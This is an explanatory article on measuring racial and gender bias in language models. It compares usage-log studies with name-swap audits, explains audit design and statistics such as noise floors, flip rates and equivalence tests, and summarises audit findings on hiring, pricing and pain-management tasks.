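# Usage logs and name-swap audits as ways to detect unfair treatment by language models

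## The two methods and what they are looking for

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and an employer can use the same kind of model to read and rate job applications. Both uses raise a question that people have long asked about landlords, bosses and officials, which is whether some groups get worse treatment because of their race, sex or another trait that ought not to matter. Researchers mostly study this in one of two ways. They examine records of real use, or they run experiments, sending a model the same text several times and changing only a name or some other sign of who the person is.

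### Two cases of unfair treatment

Suppose an employer has a language model score résumés from 1 to 5, and the same résumé gets a 4 under the name Greg Baker but a 3 under the name Jamal Jones. If gaps like this keep appearing, the model treats applicants unfairly, and the applicants it harms may never have used it. A chatbot can also treat its own users unfairly, for example if it gives women less accurate answers about their taxes, on average, than it gives men.

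*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) defines first-person fairness as fairness toward the user of a system. Earlier research on algorithms mostly studied third-person fairness, which is fairness toward people whom the system ranks or judges, in settings such as lending, criminal sentencing and résumé screening. Eloundou and colleagues argue that first-person fairness matters more with chatbots, since people may use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Researchers can directly average a screening system's scores or yes-or-no decisions, but a chatbot produces free text, so they first have to decide what makes one answer worse than another.

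Both cases are hypothetical, and the evidence is more mixed. Eloundou and colleagues tested six of OpenAI's own models and found no statistically significant difference in answer quality between men and women or between racial groups, though they did find harmful gender stereotypes in a small share of replies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs. The eight models tested generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. A test that looked only for lower ratings of Black applicants would have missed these differences.

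### Disparities and cue effects

Suppose a company finds in its records that its screener gave Black applicants lower scores, on average, than white applicants. A difference in average outcomes between groups is called a disparity, whatever its cause. The names may have lowered the scores, or the applicants may have differed in experience. In the second case, experience is a confounder, which is something that differs between groups and also affects the outcome. A confounder can create a disparity or hide one.

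Comparing a model's outputs for the same résumé under two names measures something narrower, the effect of the name alone. The name is a cue, the part of an input that signals which group a person belongs to. A dialect, an explicit label such as "a 60-year-old woman" or an earlier conversation can also be a cue. The cue effect is the change in a model's output when only the cue changes.

A little notation makes the relation exact. Write Y(x, c) for the model's average output when it receives request x with cue c, and suppose that everyone in group A carries cue a and everyone in group B carries cue b. Then:

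disparity = average of Y(x, a) over A's requests − average of Y(x, b) over B's requests

Adding and subtracting what A's requests would have received under B's cue splits this into two parts:

disparity = [average of Y(x, a) − Y(x, b) over A's requests] + [average of Y(x, b) over A's requests − average of Y(x, b) over B's requests]

The first bracket is the cue effect on group A's requests. The second is the difference due to the requests themselves. The two can cancel, so a model that penalizes a cue may show no disparity, and a model with no cue effect can still show a large one.

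The second bracket may contain real differences in qualifications, but it may also contain penalties for a past job or a turn of phrase that is common in one group. Gaebler and colleagues describe a screener that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of identity before it scores an application. Swapping names would not change its scores, and an auditor would be right to report that. But the rest of the application can still reveal the applicant's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed these signs from their own applications, a simple statistical classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

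### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others without adequate justification. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, give an example of each from the 2019 cases of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The agency sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test, alleging a disparate impact on women. It alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain after employees at two stores told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

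A cue effect is evidence of disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues hold that an employer engages in disparate treatment, whatever the motive, if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race. A disparity is only the first step in a disparate-impact claim. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News Service, Knappenberger (2026) describes the traditional steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The worker had to show a significant statistical disparity and trace it to a specific policy. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The statistics match these legal categories only loosely, though, because large disparities alone can sometimes serve as initial evidence of intentional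 discrimination, as Kline and colleagues note.

Several federal agencies moved to abandon disparate impact in 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on it were unconstitutional, Knappenberger reported. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department dropped the standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. Agencies with this policy will have more use for evidence of cue effects than for evidence of disparities. The empirical question has not changed, and a company that wants to know whether its chatbot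 serves some users badly still has reason to measure both.

### The log study and the name-swap audit

A usage log is a stored record of the prompts real people typed into a deployed system, the responses they got, and any data about the user or the session. In a log study, researchers compare outcomes across groups without changing anything. They might check whether replies to women contain more errors than replies to men, adjusting for the topic of the question. The companies that run the systems keep most logs private, though two collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat, are public. Logs are limited by selection, meaning which people and conversations end up in the data. People who gave up on a chatbot or never tried it appear rarely or not at all. Users also seldom state their race or sex, so researchers use a proxy label, an estimate of a person's group based on a name, an address or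 the text itself.

In a name-swap audit, researchers send a model copies of each input that differ only in a name or another cue, then compare the outputs. Social scientists call the same design a correspondence audit. An audit requires no data about users, and anyone who can query the model can run one. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so auditors also need to know the noise floor, which is how often the model's answer changes when they rerun a prompt unchanged. If the answer flips as often between two runs for Greg as it does between Greg and Jamal, the flips alone are not evidence that the name mattered.

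### From housing tests to job applications

Activists in the United States ran the first audits in the 1940s and 1950s with some help from academics, as Gaddis (2018) recounts in *Audit Studies*. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, describe an early series in New York in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester visited a real estate broker and asked about a certain type of apartment, and a white tester then made the same request. The organizers found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms tested. In Britain, the researcher W. W. Daniel sent out trios of testers in the late 1960s because he doubted that interviews and surveys would be accurate. His results helped bring about a 1968 law against racial discrimination in housing and employment. The US housing department took up the method in 1977 with 3,264 audits across 40 metropolitan areas, and sponsored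 further national studies in 1989, 2000 and 2012.

Even with training, two in-person testers are never the same in everything but race, and testers who know the purpose of a study may behave accordingly. Letters avoid both problems. As Oh and Yinger point out, a researcher can assign a race to a letter at random, which is impossible with a person. Two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, ran the first correspondence audit in 1969, sending 256 written applications to 128 job postings. However, researchers using this method see only the first response and none of the later dealings.

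*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known study of this kind. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They chose first names that were distinctively white or Black in Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not read as Black. For most ads, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name.

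Resumes with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent, a ratio of 1.5. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white-sounding names and from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black-sounding names, and the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is not a job, that some employers may not notice a name or read it as a sign of race, and that newspaper ads leave out the jobs people find through friends.

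Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in a 2022 paper. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large US employers, for up to 125 jobs at each. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the Black contact rate, which was proportionally much smaller than the 2004 gap.

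Because they sent several applications to each firm, the researchers could also compare firms. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify 23 firms as discriminating while keeping the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent. Men and women had about the same chance of contact overall, but some firms favored men and others favored women, with a standard deviation across firms of 2.7 percentage points. This gender result is the more useful warning for anyone who audits a language model, because averaging over many different tasks could likewise hide opposite effects.

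### The wider meaning of "algorithm audit"

In the social sciences, an "audit" is a field experiment, but computer scientists have borrowed the word and use it more loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including purely observational ones. Some algorithm audits stay close to the correspondence design by using "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users. Others manipulate nothing, such as the Citizen Browser project, for which the news organization The Markup had a panel of volunteers install a browser that tracked data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts.

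*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits, using a definition that included both experiments and other kinds of analysis. Only 21 of them dealt mainly with discrimination. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "audit" alone whether a study estimates a cue effect, a disparity or something else.

### What random assignment gives and what a log holds

Gaddis works from a definition of racial discrimination as differential treatment, on the basis of race, that puts a racial group at a disadvantage. Ordinary records can show a person's race and the disadvantage, but they cannot directly show the differential treatment. Researchers have to infer it by controlling for everything else that might explain the disadvantage, and they can never be sure they have included everything, because an employer sees things about an applicant that no survey contains.

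Random assignment removes the need to list every other way the résumés might differ. When a coin toss decides which résumé gets which name, long careers, employment gaps and spelling mistakes appear under both sets of names about equally often, as does anything nobody thought to measure. With enough résumés, the name is the only systematic difference left. Language models allow an even tighter comparison. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would grow suspicious, but a model that starts each session afresh has no memory of the first copy. The researcher can therefore send the same text with only the name changed, and any difference in the responses must come from the name or the model's own randomness.

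An experiment, however, covers only the prompts its designers chose. A log contains real requests in their real proportions, which matter because the effects of cues vary with the task. Eloundou and colleagues found the most harmful gender stereotypes in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. An auditor who tested stories and code in equal numbers would get an average that might not match any real population of users. Logs also record the ways people reveal who they are, including differences between groups in writing style and choice of topic. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name misses these differences.

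Replay combines some of the strengths of both methods. Researchers take a real prompt from a log and send it to the model again with the user's apparent identity changed. Eloundou and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations, but only with the first message of each, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

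## How a name-swap audit is built and analysed

To run a name-swap audit, an auditor picks a decision, writes cases for the model to decide, and chooses names to put on them. The auditor then sends the model every combination of case and name, usually several times, and compares the average answers. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a gap between groups that has nothing to do with the groups, or hide a real one.

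### The decision and the base cases

A base case is the text that stays the same while the name changes, such as a résumé with a blank where the name goes. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to draft theirs for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They collected 96 decisions that someone might ask a model to make, such as approving a loan or granting a visa, and had the model write a paragraph about each with blanks for age, race and gender. A "yes" had to be good for the person described, so that a higher chance of "yes" always meant better treatment. They then read all 96 and removed 26, including some about children, where filling in the age would have produced phrases like "a 90-year-old child".

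A base case must also require the model to make a judgment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. In their pilot, the text included the patient's own rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83 and 61 percent of responses. A copied rating cannot vary with the patient's race, so the pilot would have found no bias in almost any model. For the main study, they replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

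Easy cases cause a similar problem. In a later round of the same study, 9 of 17 model configurations offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so no other patient could be offered one much more often.

### Choosing the names

Bertrand and Mullainathan had only 30 people's opinions of each name, but auditors can now draw on much larger lists. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (2023), Crabtree, Kim and colleagues showed 600 full names to about 4,000 US respondents and collected more than 44,000 ratings of perceived race, income, education and citizenship. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. They also assumed people with Black or Hispanic names had less schooling and earned less.

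Swapping Greg for Jose may therefore change an applicant's apparent income and citizenship along with his ethnicity. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about class from five surveys in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most also strongly signal age, and that people read the older-sounding ones as white much more often than as Black. Birth records are a poor way to correct for this because the ages people guessed did not match the names' real average birth years well.

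Whether this is a flaw depends on what the auditor wants to measure. An auditor who wants the effect of race alone should pick names that people rate alike on income, education and age. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats people called Lakisha may prefer to keep the associations, because they affect how real people with that name are perceived. In either case, the lists record what people infer from a name, and a model may infer something else.

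Matching also has limits. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an auditor needs several names per group.

Young and Matthews used two white male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. When only the name signaled identity, one of their models, Google's gemma3, gave every other group slightly higher pain ratings than white men. Nearly all of the gap came from Greg Baker. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. An audit with Greg Baker as the only white male name would have misleadingly suggested that the model took everyone else's pain more seriously than a white man's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between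 the two names, so Greg Baker's low scores may be due to chance.

### Crossing every name with every case

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, audited five models on hiring, lending and emergency triage. For each domain they took 12 base profiles and 40 names from Elder and Hayes's database, five for each combination of race and gender. They put every name on every profile, which made 480 applications per domain and meant that no group could have weaker applications than another.

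In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule gave each application only some of the names, and the Black names happened to go to weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the ones that got white names. As a result, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one of the new wordings. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the rewording changed the gap by about 0.01. The schedule had introduced the kind of confounding that name-swap audits are meant to prevent.

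### Fixing the output and repeating the runs

Auditors usually ask for answers that a program can read. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision written as 1 or 0, or a ranking of four candidates, and told the models to return only the numbers. A few responses will still be unusable, and the auditor should check that they are not concentrated in one group. Young and Matthews found 70 unusable responses among 58,080, with no sign that they depended on the patient's identity. They acknowledge that a model might show a bias in free text that it cannot show in a single number.

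A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one, partly at random. Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability of "yes" directly, so they could measure how close a decision was with a single query. They analyzed the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a probability that is already 0.95 has little room to rise. On this scale, an increase of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. An auditor who sees only the final answer has to send the same prompt several times and average the answers.

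### What the audit estimates

With Y(x, c) again standing for the model's average output for request x with cue c, an audit of n base cases, numbered i = 1 to n, estimates:

average cue effect = (1/n) × sum over i of [Y(xᵢ, a) − Y(xᵢ, b)]

When an audit uses several names per group, Y(xᵢ, a) is the average over group A's names. The formula matches the cue-effect part of a disparity, except that it averages over cases the auditor chose instead of requests that people in group A made.

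In an audit of human employers, researchers can't observe how an employer would respond to the same application under both names, because the applications have to look unrelated. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied even the fonts and layouts, and Kline and colleagues randomized many details of the eight applications they sent to each job. In any one sample, one name may therefore get better résumés by chance.

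Suppose one résumé deserves a score of 2 and another a 4, and a Black name lowers the score by 0.1. If the Black name is on the weaker résumé, the white name scores 2.1 points higher. If it is on the stronger one, the Black name scores 1.9 points higher. A researcher who gives each résumé only one name needs many résumés to average out these differences and detect the 0.1 effect. A model can score each résumé under both names, and the two scores then differ by 0.1, apart from the model's own randomness.

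### Allowing for differences between names and cases

To get from scores to a conclusion about groups, Vohra and Ravikiran fitted a regression with random intercepts for profiles and names. In simplified form:

score = baseline + group effect + case intercept + name intercept + noise

The case intercept is how much better or worse a case does than the average case, whatever name is on it. The name intercept is how much better or worse one name does than other names from the same group. The intercepts are called random because the regression treats these cases and names as a sample from the many that the auditor could have used. It estimates how much the intercepts vary and widens the uncertainty about the group effect to account for that variation.

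When every name appears on every case, the case intercepts cancel out of the comparison between groups, which leaves:

measured gap = group effect + (average name intercept in A − average name intercept in B) + noise

More cases and more reruns reduce the noise but don't change the term in parentheses. If name intercepts have a standard deviation of s and each group has J names, the variance of that term is 2s²/J, so only more names can reduce it. With one name per group, the measured gap is the group effect plus the effect specific to Greg minus the effect specific to Jamal, and no number of reruns can separate them. Vohra and Ravikiran used several names per group in their audit, so they could check whether names within a group differed. The names behaved almost identically, and removing any one of the 40 changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

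The effect of the cue can also vary from case to case. Tamkin and colleagues used a regression to estimate a separate effect for each decision. They found that averaging the differences gave nearly the same overall result, because their data included every combination. Young and Matthews averaged the differences within each case and then treated the case as the unit of analysis.

With only a few cases, this last approach cannot produce a very small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if identity has no effect. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of their own. If identity has no effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. In the most extreme outcome, all six differences have the same sign. This has a probability of 2/64, or 0.031, and rerunning the cases cannot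 produce a smaller p-value. Young and Matthews therefore added 50 cases from an existing dataset, which provided most of the statistical evidence.

### Correcting for many tests

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, one for every combination of three domains, four group contrasts and three answer formats. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 36 tests of an even-handed model would produce 1.8 false alarms on average. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5 percent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by 36. That result and all those before it count as findings.

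Holm's method is stricter and limits the chance of even one false alarm. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with the white male patient. For gemma3's ratings under name cues, this correction raised their smallest p-value from 0.015 to 0.103.

No correction for multiple comparisons helps if the auditor tries many comparisons and reports only some of them, so it is better to choose the main test in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. Young and Matthews did not preregister their study and describe the analyses as exploratory.

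### Measuring the noise floor

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often a yes-or-no answer changes when the name changes. An auditor needs the noise floor to interpret it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for a clinical agent, a language model that works through a patient's case in steps. It judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes drugs and writes up the visit. The researchers released their testing software, FairMedAgent, so that others can take the same measurement.

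The researchers ran each of 16 invented patients through the agent ten times without changing a word, and recorded six yes-or-no actions each time. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so there were 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The two runs in a pair disagreed in 374 of these, which gives a noise floor of 8.7 percent.

The floor varied a lot by action. It was 2.2 percent for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of its inconsistency may come from a vague question. The disagreement was also concentrated in a few hard decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action, the agent gave the same answer all ten times.

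Across six models, the pooled floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so an auditor cannot infer a model's floor from its size or from the floor of a similar system. A handful of cases is also too few to measure it. An earlier attempt with four patients gave a floor of 13.6 percent for the main model.

Setting the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero reduces a model's disagreement with itself but doesn't always eliminate it. It eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and cut it by 89 percent in the fourth. A model hosted by an outside company still disagreed with itself in 22 of 960 comparisons. Hosting services process many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on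 the mix of requests can change which word scores highest.

Temperature zero can also be the wrong setting for an audit, because if an employer's screener runs with some randomness, an auditor who removes that randomness is testing a different system. Suppose a name moves the chance of "yes" from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature zero the name flips the answer every time, while in the employer's system it hardly matters. Taking a majority vote over five runs raises the same concern, and it reduced the main model's floor only from 8.7 to 5.3 percent.

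An auditor must also measure the flip rate and the floor in the same way. Young and Matthews used the same seed, a number that starts the model's random choices, for both patients in a pair so that chance would affect both responses alike. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the seed, gemma3's answer about strong opioids changed 5.7 percent of the time. When they kept the patient and changed the seed, it changed 17.9 percent of the time. The first rate was lower because the seed stayed the same. When they changed both the patient and the seed, the flip rate was 19.3 percent, close to the floor.

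### Why flip rates hide real shifts

A flip rate well above the floor suggests that the cue matters, but the cue can still matter when the flip rate is near the floor.

Suppose a screener says yes to a certain résumé 30 percent of the time under the name Jamal and 40 percent of the time under the name Greg. Run it once under each name. The answers differ if Jamal gets a yes and Greg a no, or the reverse:

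flip rate = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46

Now run it twice under the same name. The answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

noise floor for Jamal = 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42

noise floor for Greg = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48

The average noise floor is 45 percent and the flip rate is 46 percent. Greg's chance of an interview is a third higher than Jamal's, and the flip rate has risen by one percentage point. In general, for probabilities p and q:

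flip rate − average noise floor = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess flip rate is the square of the effect, so a small effect barely raises it. A gap of 3.2 percentage points, like the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, would raise the flip rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The formula also requires measuring the floor, which is the flip rate when nothing is changed, for both names. An auditor who measured it only for Greg would get 48 percent, and changing the name would then seem to cause fewer flips than changing nothing.

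A flip rate leaves out the direction of each flip. If an auditor sent 1,000 résumés like this one, each once under each name, they should expect about 460 flips. Only Greg would get a yes in about 280 of them, and only Jamal in about 180. If the name had no effect, the flips would split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce, and 280 to 180 easily is. The difference between the two counts, 100 in 1,000, also matches the 10-point gap.

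An audit that uses signed differences still needs enough cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an audit in which the cue raised the chance of "yes" by 10 percentage points in every case, with one run per cue. McNemar's test detected the effect 0.4 percent of the time with 16 cases, 44 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 300. They then had the cue raise the chance in half the cases and lower it in the other half. Even with 300 cases, the test found a difference only 5 percent of the time, no more often than its permitted rate of false alarms. To find effects that cancel like this, an auditor has to run each case many times under both cues and estimate the difference for each case.

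### Getting information from a null result

An audit may find no difference because the model is fair or because the audit was too weak to detect one. Auditors commonly distinguish these cases by reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the audit would have an 80 percent chance of finding. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, this is about 2.8 times the standard error. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings had a standard error of 0.023 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.064 points on the five-point scale.

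They also planted disparities, which means adding a gap of known size to the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. In the triage rankings, the results were:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero. This analysis would detect a gap of 0.25 but could easily miss one of 0.10.

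As a placebo, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran controls that varied the patient's eye color or an invented nationality. If eye color affects the decisions as much as race does, the model may be reacting to any change in the text rather than to race itself.

An equivalence test can show that any gap is smaller than a chosen size, which a mere failure to find a gap cannot. The auditor sets a margin and rules out a gap that large in either direction if the whole 90 percent interval lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin at 0.090 rating points, the advantage for Black applicants that Martin Lukk had reported in an audit of charitable aid decisions. Their own estimate for hiring was 0.047 points in favor of Black names, and the upper end of the 90 percent interval was 0.084, just inside the margin. The 95 percent interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero, but the result was not significant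 after correction for multiple tests. Black names may well have a small advantage, but the data count against one as large as Lukk reported.

Their first sample of rankings was too small to rule out the largest gap Lukk had reported, 0.067 positions. They collected 12,000 more candidate rankings, and the combined data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. Because they decided to collect more after seeing the first result, as they disclose, this evidence is somewhat weaker than a test with a sample size fixed in advance. Their intervals also leave out run-to-run variation in the models, so the true bounds may be a little wider.

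This analysis depends on choosing a sensible margin. For ratings on the 0-to-10 pain scale, Young and Matthews used a margin of one point, half the two-point change that counts as clinically important, and every difference fell within it. They acknowledge that this margin is generous, because the two-point benchmark comes from changes within individual patients, and they also report tighter margins. For strong opioids, they set the margin at 10 percentage points. With their six original cases and four models, no difference was statistically significant, but the intervals extended to 25 points in one direction and 20 in the other. These results therefore cannot rule out a gap in opioid treatment that would matter a great deal to patients.

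## What name-swap audits have found

Researchers have run name-swap audits on dozens of language models, with mixed results. In 2023 and 2024, some audits found penalties for Black people and women, while others found advantages for the same groups. Several audits from 2026 found average differences close to zero. Newer models may explain part of the change, but results also depend on the task, because the same model can favor women in one task and penalize them in another.

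### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested its 2023 model Claude 2.0. They filled in each of their 70 decisions with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave them 9,450 prompts. The model was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than to a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to say yes to people older than 60. When the prompts stated race outright, it favored Black people over white people in almost all the decisions. When only a name signaled race, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The researchers removed most of the differences by changing the prompt, for example by adding that discrimination is illegal.

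Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025; first posted in 2024) reached the opposite result with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *What's in a Name?*. They asked the model for advice about a named person, such as what to offer for the person's bicycle, car or house, what starting salary to propose, or how likely the person was to win a chess match or an election. They ran each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, for a total of 168,000 answers. Every answer was a number, so they could detect smaller differences than yes-or-no answers would show.

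When the prompt gave no other details, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or a car if the seller had a Black-sounding name. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men. Black women's names got the worst results in every scenario except sports, and the pattern did not depend on a few unusual names. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, gave similar results. The one consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favored Black players.

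Adding detail to the prompt had mixed effects. Giving the make, model and year shrank the gaps for bicycles and cars, but describing a house created a racial gap. In some answers GPT-4 explicitly assumed that a white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. Including a relevant number in the prompt worked much better. When the prompt gave the standard price-guide value of a 2015 Honda Accord, $15,000, the suggested offers became virtually identical across names. Similar figures also removed the gaps in most other scenarios.

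The reason may be the same one that spoiled the pilot of the pain audit, in which models copied the patient's own rating. A model given a number in the prompt can base its answer on that number instead of guessing from a name. Companies can use this to reduce bias by supplying a price estimate, but an auditor who includes one may miss a bias that appears when real users leave it out.

Salinas and colleagues regard the gaps they found as possible evidence of disparate impact, because they changed names, which are only correlated with race. Others treat the effect of a cue such as a name as evidence of disparate treatment.

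Results from audits of résumé screening differed in the same way. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reported that three models favored white-sounding names 85 percent of the time when ranking résumés. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) tested ten models and found that seven significantly disadvantaged men in at least one industry. This bias was strongest in healthcare.

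### Race and sex together in résumé scores

An auditor who studies race and sex separately can miss much of the pattern. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, work history and skills at random from real-world data, then gave each résumé one randomly chosen name. No résumé appeared under two names, so they relied on the large sample to balance the groups.

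| Applicant's name | Average score compared with white men |
|---|---|
| White woman | +0.223 |
| Black woman | +0.379 |
| Black man | −0.303 |

Among men, a Black name lowered the score by 0.303 points. Among women, it raised the score by 0.156 points (0.379 − 0.223). The two effects average to a penalty of about 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. An auditor who compared only Black names with white names would have found almost no difference, even though the model clearly scored Black men lower than white men.

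An average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 can affect who passes an employer's cutoff, because GPT-3.5 gave most of its scores in multiples of five. If 6 percent of Black men's résumés dropped by five points and the rest stayed the same, the group's average would fall by 0.3, and some of those applicants would land below the cutoff. An and colleagues estimated that with a cutoff of 80, which about 35 percent of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, while white women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

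The pattern held when An and colleagues added full job advertisements to the prompt and reran the analysis on 500 random subsamples. They acknowledge that their short, standardized résumés for entry-level jobs may not represent applications for more skilled work. Their 2025 version covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five scored women higher than men and most scored Black men lower than white men.

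### The same hiring task across 14 models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on the same hiring task. The researchers wrote four candidate profiles for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, then made two versions of each profile, one with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. Each model decided, yes or no, whether each candidate should get a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race, and a similar procedure gave 48,048 pairs for sex in 13 of the models.

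The table shows seven of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favored white names or men, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Model and release year | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
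| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by about as much as the large employers that Kline and colleagues tested. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no clear difference. Of the 12 later models with results for sex, ten favored women and two favored neither sex.

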